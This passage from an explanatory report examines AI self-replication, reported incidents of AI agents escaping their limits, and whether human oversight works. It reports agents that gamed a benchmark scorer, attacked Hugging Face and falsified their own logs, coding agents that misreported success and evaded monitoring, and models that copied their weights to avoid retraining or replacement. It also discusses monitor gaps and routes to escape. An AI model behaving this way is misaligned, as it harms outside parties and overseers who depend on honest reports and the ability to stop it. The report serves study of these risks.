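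They also built a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started a worm on one of them. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could complete the whole process, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, their success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, Nolan reports.

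Zhou and Freeman call the network result an upper bound on success in the real world, because the imitation devices accepted connections without a login. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The models that might fit on the devices could not do the copying.

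Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. They roughly estimate that a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that they had left the target machines open. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He is right that it did not show a small model replicating by itself, and Zhou and Freeman do not say that it did. Their results are more useful for showing what small models still lack, which is mainly the ability to carry out the steps in order without mistakes. The experiments did not test real, protected devices, so a small model that matched GLM-5.2 could still fail on them.

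An even newer line of work doesn't involve copying the weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) examines whether a model can write the program and the training material that produce its offspring. Copying alone cannot lead to evolution because a copied file is identical to the original, but newly trained offspring could differ from their parent. The first experiments use models with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the 9-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's tests. For now, they are more relevant to the theory of replication than to computer security.

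### Whether models try

Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the capability it measured rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers set up a situation that gave them a reason to.

In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Other researchers found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them. Both experiments were controlled, and no weights escaped.

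A model may also copy itself because doing so helps it complete its task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test in which agents must keep a service running with limited resources while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. In an earlier study of similar operational pressure, cited in the same paper, more than half of the models attempted self-replication when they had access to a cluster of machines. Engineers routinely add copies to keep a busy service available, but copying becomes dangerous when an agent ignores a quota or an instruction not to spread. Whether the agent was protecting itself or its task makes little difference to the people who have to remove the copies.

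These results fit the argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and Air and colleagues expect the tendency to avoid shutdown to strengthen as companies train agents for longer tasks. Thorstad could still be right that an AI with several goals might accept shutdown when it matters. We cannot tell from these experiments which view is correct, because they show what models do under particular pressures, not how often those pressures will arise in use.

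Some behaviour has gone beyond what researchers intended to provoke. According to Live Science, scientists linked to Alibaba said in a December 2025 study that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Most of what follows comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

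On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the assigned flaw gave no way in.

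Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal tool. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

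The agents seem to have attacked chiefly to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR found no sign that they were mainly after a stolen answer key. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

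The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found some falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. Those records are among the main things a person overseeing the agents would check.

Activity wound down and the message board grew quieter after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended at that point, so the episode is poor evidence that an overseer would have stopped it in time. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, in several batches, so this was not self-replication. It also fell short of a loss of control in Bengio's sense, but OpenAI had failed to limit what the agents could reach and whom they could work with. The agents were trying to pass a test, and hundreds of them attacked an outside company in the attempt.

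The investigation had considerable limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

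METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see it before publication or check its claims. The scale and sequence of events are therefore better established than why the agents acted as they did.

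### Anthropic's tests and the risk inside companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. Cybersecurity tests generally ask a model to attack something, so these incidents are weaker evidence of what models are inclined to do than the Hugging Face attack is. They do show that a simple human mistake can remove a barrier that a test depends on for safety.

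METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 concluded that AI agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not sustain it. In a summary of the report, the podcaster Robert Wiblin considers rogue AI inside a company a practical security issue that AI companies will increasingly have to deal with.

Part of the evidence came from David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. He found several that a model could exploit to run a rogue deployment. He also found that leading models were very bad at some of the necessary tasks, including hiding secrets from the AI systems that monitored them. The assessment came out two months before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack involved far more agents than the word "small" suggests, but its end is consistent with METR's view that such activity would be hard to keep going.

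### What still limits escape

Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. Nolan notes that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and would need data-centre equipment to run. Smaller models are easier to host, but Qwen3.5-122B still takes up about 119 gigabytes and needed two high-end chips in Palisade's tests. Only a small fraction of servers connected to the internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding suitable servers that a model could also break into, but they did not test this step.

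An AI system could rent a machine instead, if it had money. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A thousand copies would cost up to $48,000 a day, and they would have to earn or steal the money. Stealing computing power would avoid the bill but give the owner a reason to look for the intruder. Household devices would cost the copies nothing and have less attentive owners, but a model running at the speed of Anthropic's TV boxes would get little done.

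Replication also leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and activity on AI chips. These would stand out in a dentist's office but are routine at a company that works with AI. Each copy in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, so a system could spread well before a typical organisation noticed the first intrusion.

None of these limits is permanent. Capable models are getting smaller, and more organisations are buying the chips that run them. Copying the most powerful systems would also require stealing their weights from a frontier company, which can make that theft harder without relying on others. This barrier doesn't exist for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where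 they are here to stay".

### Criminals as the nearer danger

Some experts think people should worry less about an AI that decides to escape than about people who use one, according to Live Science's coverage of Palisade's experiment. There is a good case for this view. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use self-spreading software and have obvious reasons to want a version that can adapt to unfamiliar machines. They can download an open-weight model instead of stealing one from a frontier company, and they can choose the first targets and pay for the first servers. An AI system acting alone would have to manage all of this itself and would need a reason to begin.

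Air and colleagues agree that a rogue AI faces additional barriers. Their experiment also resembles criminal use of an AI more than it resembles an AI going rogue, since a person launched the agent and told it what to do.

A model that goes rogue and one that a criminal releases pose similar problems for human control. Once copies are running on thousands of machines, even the criminal who launched them may be unable to call them back. Better security on ordinary devices and faster detection would help in both cases. The main difference is what a developer can do in advance. Training a model to refuse harmful tasks may reduce the risk that it goes rogue, but a criminal with an open-weight model can remove that training. Defence against criminal use therefore depends more on protecting everyone's machines, and no single AI company has much commercial reason to pay for that.

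### Replication in company safety policies

Frontier AI companies publish policies listing the dangerous capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI both once included self-replication among these capabilities. In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it triggered a stricter level of safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the thresholds for that level. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to those it only researches, so a high score no longer delays a release.

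Air and colleagues describe these changes but do not give the companies' reasons. One possible defence is that replication does no damage by itself, so a company might do better to set limits on the abilities that would make copies dangerous, such as hacking. A closed model also cannot copy itself until it has its own weights, so securing those weights is a more direct safeguard than a test score. Anthropic's October experiments show that a company can remove a threshold and still study replication.

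The timing is still hard to defend. Both companies loosened their commitments while measured capability was rising, and Anthropic dropped its threshold in the same year that Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent in Palisade's test. Unlike most dangerous abilities, replication also affects whether people can correct a mistake afterwards. If a faulty model has copied itself outside its developer's data centre, the developer cannot withdraw the copies it cannot find. That is a reason to keep a threshold for replication even if the copies would do little harm at first.

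## Does human oversight work in practice?

Human oversight makes an AI system safer only if the overseer stops bad decisions without stopping too many good ones. Oversight had one famous success during the Cold War, but experiments and recent incidents are less encouraging. They suggest that its effectiveness depends heavily on the conditions in which the overseer works.

### The false alarm of 1983

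On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when the satellite warning system reported a US missile launch. Within minutes it was reporting five. Petrov could declare the warning false or pass it to his superiors, who would decide whether to strike back. He had roughly 15 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

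Petrov doubted the warning because his training had led him to expect an all-out attack, not a handful of missiles, and because he did not completely trust the fairly new satellite system (WGBH, 2017). Ground radar, which he knew to be more reliable, could not confirm a launch, though it detected missiles only well after they had taken off. He told his commander that the system was giving false information, and about 23 minutes later he knew he had been right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch.

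The episode is weak evidence that a human check prevents disaster. Petrov was not certain at the time, and he described his decision as an even bet in an Associated Press interview carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). A single success also rules out little, since an officer who misjudged nine alarms out of ten would still have a one-in-ten chance of getting any one alarm right. If the attack had been real, acting on the same gut feeling would look like negligence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by WGBH, thinks the protocols required Petrov to report the launch. The outcome therefore depended partly on who was on duty that night.

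Petrov added information that the satellites could not, because he compared their warning with the radar and with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start. A second officer with only the satellite display would have been a much weaker check.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies, mostly of AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

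That result could have been due to older technology. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI clearly outperformed people without it (g = 0.53). If results follow a normal distribution, the average assisted person did better than about 70 per cent of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that included AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Newer AI has not closed the gap, and the two estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the gap has grown.

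A human reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a reviewer catches three of its five mistakes but also overrules five correct answers. Two of the AI's mistakes survive and the reviewer adds five, so the pair makes seven errors where the AI alone would have made five. Automation bias leads reviewers to catch fewer mistakes, while too much distrust leads them to overrule more correct answers. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers that could be wrongly overruled.

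The calculation changes if some errors matter more than others. If a missed mistake does ten times as much damage as a needless override, the same reviewer cuts the total damage from 50 units to 25. The experiments mostly measure average performance on things such as speed, accuracy and creative quality. A rare catastrophe hardly affects an average, so the experiments don't settle whether people should review dangerous actions.

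The pooled figure is also a poor guide to any particular job, because about 94 per cent of the variation in the comparisons with the better performer reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues treat their findings about what makes combinations work as hypotheses, because the studies differ in several ways at once and the analysis cannot isolate the effect of each difference.

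Human-AI combinations did better, though, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In most approval schemes, a person instead repeats a judgement the AI has already made, often with less time and data. A grid operator might get more from an engineer who decides which areas must never lose power than from one who approves every switching decision.

People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, but explanations that help people accept correct answers may also lead them to accept wrong ones.

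### When an oversight rule makes things worse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. An agency can defend an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews each decision. If that official cannot reliably catch the errors, the algorithm is as flawed as before but attracts less scrutiny. Green thinks such rules give a "false sense of security" and let agencies avoid accountability for the harm. The official may then take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

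Some flaws are almost impossible to detect by reviewing decisions one at a time. An official who checks benefit claims this way may find each refusal plausible and never notice that the algorithm refuses one group far more often than another.

Whether Green is right about a particular rule depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, even a mediocre reviewer might prevent some harm. If lawmakers accepted the algorithm only because they were promised human review, the rule has made things worse. How often the second case occurs is hard to measure, but agencies have a clear incentive to add a reviewer, since doing so costs much less than fixing or abandoning a system.

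Green proposes shifting the main burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions, not removing the reviewers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

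The proposal would delay some useful systems, and a small agency might struggle to run the necessary tests. For a critical system the delay seems worth it, because otherwise the agency would find out during an emergency whether the overseer notices errors. The proposal covers only government agencies, so it would not apply to an AI company that uses agents inside its own business.

### Military decision support

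When an AI recommends targets or interprets warnings, an officer still makes the final decision, but may have too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Such a system may therefore be less safe than it looks when compared with an autonomous weapon.

Suppose a system proposes 200 targets a day and an officer needs 30 minutes to check one properly. An officer can check 20 in a ten-hour shift, so the army needs ten officers. If it has only one, that officer has three minutes per target, which may be enough to confirm that a file is complete but is hardly enough to question the intelligence in it. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, ten of each day's targets are mistakes, and an officer will have approved all of them.

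An army can solve this problem by hiring more reviewers or capping the number of proposals. Either would give up some of the speed or savings that made the system attractive, so commanders may be tempted to shorten the review instead. People also make mistakes when they choose targets without AI, so the system's error rate should be compared with that of the staff it replaces. But a system with a lower error rate can still cause more wrongful deaths if it proposes more targets. If the staff made two mistakes in 20 targets and the system makes ten in 200, the error rate halves but the number of mistakes rises fivefold.

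Extra staff don't help when a single decision is urgent, as with a missile warning. Faster AI analysis would give leaders more time to think only if the armed forces didn't use the time saved to act sooner.

AI could also hide the kind of evidence that helped Petrov. He could weigh the satellite and radar reports against each other because they reached him separately. A system that merged both into a single probability of attack might be more accurate most of the time, but the officer would no longer see that the two sources disagreed. Designers could keep the sources visible, but a hurried officer would then have more to read.

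If there is too little time for a useful review, humans have to exercise control earlier, when commanders decide whether to use the system and what it may do. Calling the last-minute approval "human control" would only hide the need for this earlier control.

### Supervising AI agents

Someone who supervises a coding agent faces the problem of volume on a smaller scale. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, its user will see a harmful one about once a working week. By then the user has approved hundreds of harmless requests and has good reason to stop reading them. Letting the agent proceed without asking saves time, but it moves the user from in the loop to on the loop, where they have to notice problems without being asked to review each action.

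Users step in, as people at OpenAI did in many of their agents' longer tasks, but they often depend on the agent's own account of its work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Other agents added unauthorised changes to a project's main code or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

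Two per cent amounts to roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour in this sample alone. A user who reads only the closing summary would miss these cases.

### How long companies take to notice

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from an Australian government body. It retrieved public and non-public files from the portal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports no evidence that it accessed personal information.

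*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts to show how slowly people found out about the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

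OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach, and better monitoring could have shortened that time. After recording the breach, it took another 29 days to send its email. Monitoring tools would not have helped with this, but a firm rule about whom to tell, and by when, might have. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have responded better.

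In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

Another incident took even longer to discover. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents in the summer but missed this one because the search left out some tests that also had internet access. Staff found the omitted transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

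Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 75 years to review them at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People cannot read this many records themselves, so they have to judge whether an AI reviewer is trustworthy, which is a different skill from spotting misconduct.

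Detection can be much faster. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Even with good detection, the agent had far longer to act than Petrov had to decide.

### How good the monitoring is

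Monitoring that happens after an AI system acts can limit damage, but even when it is fast, it cannot prevent the first harmful act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes this "asynchronous" monitoring from measures that block an action before it takes effect. The difference matters most when the harm cannot be undone. An alert that arrives 15 minutes after an agent has deleted a file is useful if a backup exists, but it cannot help a patient who has died because the agent cut off power to a hospital.

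*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed that, for eleven months, neither Anthropic's staff nor its other safeguards had caught a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public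 version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the models' limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will rise as the models improve unless monitoring improves too.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in an earlier review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It accepted that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

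Giving investigators more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more evidence. METR's investigators saw much more for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra identifies a deeper problem: there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no agreed standard.

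### What an overseer needs

Oversight helps when the overseer has enough time, independent information, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and no reason to fear refusing. A serious lack of any one of these can cancel out the others. For example, an expert with full authority but only three minutes to review each target will approve much the same targets as a novice.

Whether human reviewers have enough time depends mostly on institutions. Research can produce tools that pick out the few actions worth a person's attention, but somebody still has to hire the reviewers, limit the number of decisions each one handles, or hold back an irreversible action until a person has examined it. These measures require spending money or moving more slowly, and a company or army in a race will be reluctant to do either unless its rivals do too.

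Research could contribute most by improving the information overseers have. They need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are checking, but with AI agents they often have only the agent's report and the logs. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified parts of those records. Rein thinks current systems are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct, but argues that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system. Better methods for examining what happens inside a model would give overseers another source of evidence, comparable to Petrov's radar. Institutions would still have to give outside reviewers access to the results.

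Competent oversight needs both researchers and managers. An organisation can test its reviewers by adding known errors to their work and counting how many they catch, and how many sound decisions they reject. It can then judge whether the review is worth having, based on those two numbers and how serious each kind of error is. Researchers can design such tests and look for ways to help people check systems that are better at the task than they are. Managers have to run the tests on their own staff and act on a bad result, which might mean withdrawing a popular system.

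An organisation's rules must give someone on duty the authority to stop an agent without waiting for a meeting, and that person must have a working means of doing it. Outsiders whom the agent may harm usually can't stop it. Services Australia could fix its portal, but it could not stop an agent it didn't know about, so it depended on OpenAI to act and to notify it promptly.

Amoroso and colleagues describe an officer who is safer agreeing with the AI than overriding it. That officer needs superiors who examine careless approvals as closely as mistaken refusals, because no laboratory result can remove the penalty for refusing. Petrov did not have such superiors. RFE/RL reports that his superiors questioned him intensely and at first praised him, and he said they promised him a reward that never came. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. By his account, the false alarm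 and the faults it exposed had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

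## When could it be right to give up human control?

If overseers often miss errors and sometimes add their own, people may do better to give up some control over AI. Writers have defended doing so for several reasons. Some would only stop requiring human approval for individual actions, while others would accept AI systems that nobody can correct or stop.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

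Suppose an AI decides which emergency calls get the first ambulance, and it ranks 100 of a city's 10,000 urgent calls wrongly each year. A dispatcher with a veto corrects 40 of those mistakes but overrules 90 correct rankings, leaving 150 wrong. If one in ten wrong rankings leads to a death, the veto results in five more deaths a year. The numbers are invented, but the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest the pattern is plausible.

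Some philosophers conclude that people should sometimes defer to highly reliable systems. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, sees a drawback in this, because a person who simply defers to a machine is no longer making a moral choice. That loss matters a great deal when an officer is choosing whom to attack, but a patient waiting for an ambulance would probably accept it.

An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread. A thousand human dispatchers make different mistakes at different times, but if a thousand cities use the same AI, one flaw can affect all of them on the same day, and figures from ordinary years won't reveal it. This is a reason to keep the power to switch the system off and return to human dispatchers, which doesn't require anyone to review each call. Better average performance is therefore an argument against letting dispatchers veto the AI's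 decisions, but not against letting the city correct or withdraw the system.

### Defences that cannot wait for approval

A missile about to hit a ship may leave no time for anyone to approve a response. Anti-missile systems often run with no human in or on the loop, and Wood points out that a rule requiring direct human control of every attack would forbid them. Such a rule would also forbid cyber defences that must act on their own to be useful.

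Wood argues that people can keep meaningful control even of off-the-loop weapons that nobody can override after launch, as long as people control the rules the weapons follow. Wood calls these rules the "policy loop", a term borrowed from Sean Welsh, and argues that people need not take part in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries out the rules.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not reliably from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night when the bulldozers are parked. The commander can also limit its range, set it to deactivate after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not attack. Wood thinks that if it still hits a bulldozer,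 the commander was in control and took a known risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building where there might be civilians.

Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out a decision that a person has already made. A system that recommends targets can be "will-offloading", because the officer who approves its recommendations may not have decided anything. A weapon that strikes without further human approval can therefore be under better human control than a recommendation system with an officer approving every strike.

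Wood acknowledges that the argument assumes armies act in good faith and operators are competent and know their weapons' limits. It excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and it requires narrow limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. Wood also says the argument doesn't by itself justify using the weapons it covers, since other legal and ethical objections may rule them out.

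Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that autonomous weapons are likely to fail their tracking condition, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust well enough to their surroundings. Wood replies that the law does not require weapons to reason, since the people who use them make the decisions. Circumstances can still change after launch. For example, families may flee through the area on tractors at night. Wood answers that circumstances can also change between firing a bullet and its impact, and that greater distance calls for greater precautions. But a bullet is in the air for about a second, while the anti-tank weapon may search for an hour. Wood's argument is convincing for shooting down missiles, where the target is easy to define and the danger is immediate, but it becomes weaker the longer a weapon searches and the more civilians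 live nearby.

### Control by a few

An AI that obeys its controller perfectly is only as safe as the controller, who may be a president or chief executive intent on staying in power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed many helpers. Soldiers must follow the orders, clerks must process the arrests and engineers must keep the electricity running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems do this work, the plotters need far fewer people to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that governments' dependence on their populations has historically limited how far they could pursue their own interests.

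An AI that can refuse orders may be safer in some cases than one that always obeys. Most people, for example, would want a military AI to refuse to fire on a parliament. Refusing an order still leaves the decision with other people, whereas an AI that takes over from its commanders removes it from them. Legislators can therefore require AI systems to refuse certain orders without allowing them to take control.

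A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If that is right, handing control to machines is a poor protection against tyrants, because an attempted coup could let a misaligned AI take control.

The danger of a coup is therefore a reason to spread control among more people. Suppose three of five public bodies must agree before a military AI can act, and any one of them can stop it. A lone plotter could not use the system, but a single obstructive body could disable it. That risk may be acceptable for a system that could overthrow a government, but the arrangement would work badly for missile defence. There, the bodies would have to agree on the rules in advance.

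### Duties to AI systems

If some AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, permanent human control might wrong them. People would be retraining, copying and shutting down beings that deserve better treatment. Parents are supposed to control their children for the child's good and only until the child grows up, so a comparison with parenting would not justify a company controlling an AI forever for profit.

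Even if an AI system had moral status, that wouldn't entitle it to escape correction. People have moral status, and a society may still imprison dangerous people if it treats them decently. Possible moral status is a reason not to treat AI systems cruelly, and not to decide now that human control must be permanent, whatever people learn about these systems. It is a much weaker reason to release a powerful system while nobody can tell whether it has interests or what it would do.

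In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems some rights to protect humans, not for the AIs' welfare. They expect that if companies build human-level AI, the systems will pursue long-term goals people don't want. They use game theory to argue that humans and AIs would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other side does. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, with the human payoff first.

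| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks too (1 instead of 0). So both attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. In a summary for LawAI, a legal research institute, they note that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states. A right not to be harmed needlessly, like the one some animals have, would do little. Economic rights would let humans and AIs trade over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade would far exceed those from war. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6, neither side gains by attacking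 a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still attack, because it would get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. In this example, the rights make peace stable only if both sides already trust each other to keep it.

The gains from trade also have to last. The podcast interview AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers doubts about comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But those gains may be too small to live on. If AI systems could produce far more with the land and energy that a person needs, the person might be unable to afford those resources. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger and list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among the possible safeguards, nearly the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein propose.

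Which side is right depends on how much control people still have. Offering a bargain may be the best option left if people can no longer overpower an AI. But giving an AI property while people can still correct and stop it would weaken their position. An escaped model currently has trouble paying for machines to run on, and a legal bank account would solve that problem.

### Successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), questions whether people should try to stay in charge. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) presented AI as a major and inevitable new stage in the universe's history. On this view, AI successors may be acceptable or even good, much as parents accept that their children will one day run the world without them. Sutton also opposes centralised control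 based on fear and prefers decentralised cooperation for both AIs and people.

Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. Death is inevitable, yet people have good reason to postpone it. It is also unclear whether succession is inevitable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses a historian's image in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Economic and military competition may push them through, but governments can sometimes restrain competition.

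More troubling, the successors might have no experiences. Kulveit and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's description of a civilisation that keeps growing after it has eliminated consciousness as a "Disneyland with no children". Parents have excellent evidence that their children can feel and enjoy things, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems, and it would be too late to look for it after a succession. So even someone who would welcome conscious, kind machines as heirs should want humans to keep control until humans can recognise such machines.

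Sutton's case for decentralised cooperation is easier to accept. It doesn't depend on succession, and it supports spreading control over AI among many people.

### The cost of waiting

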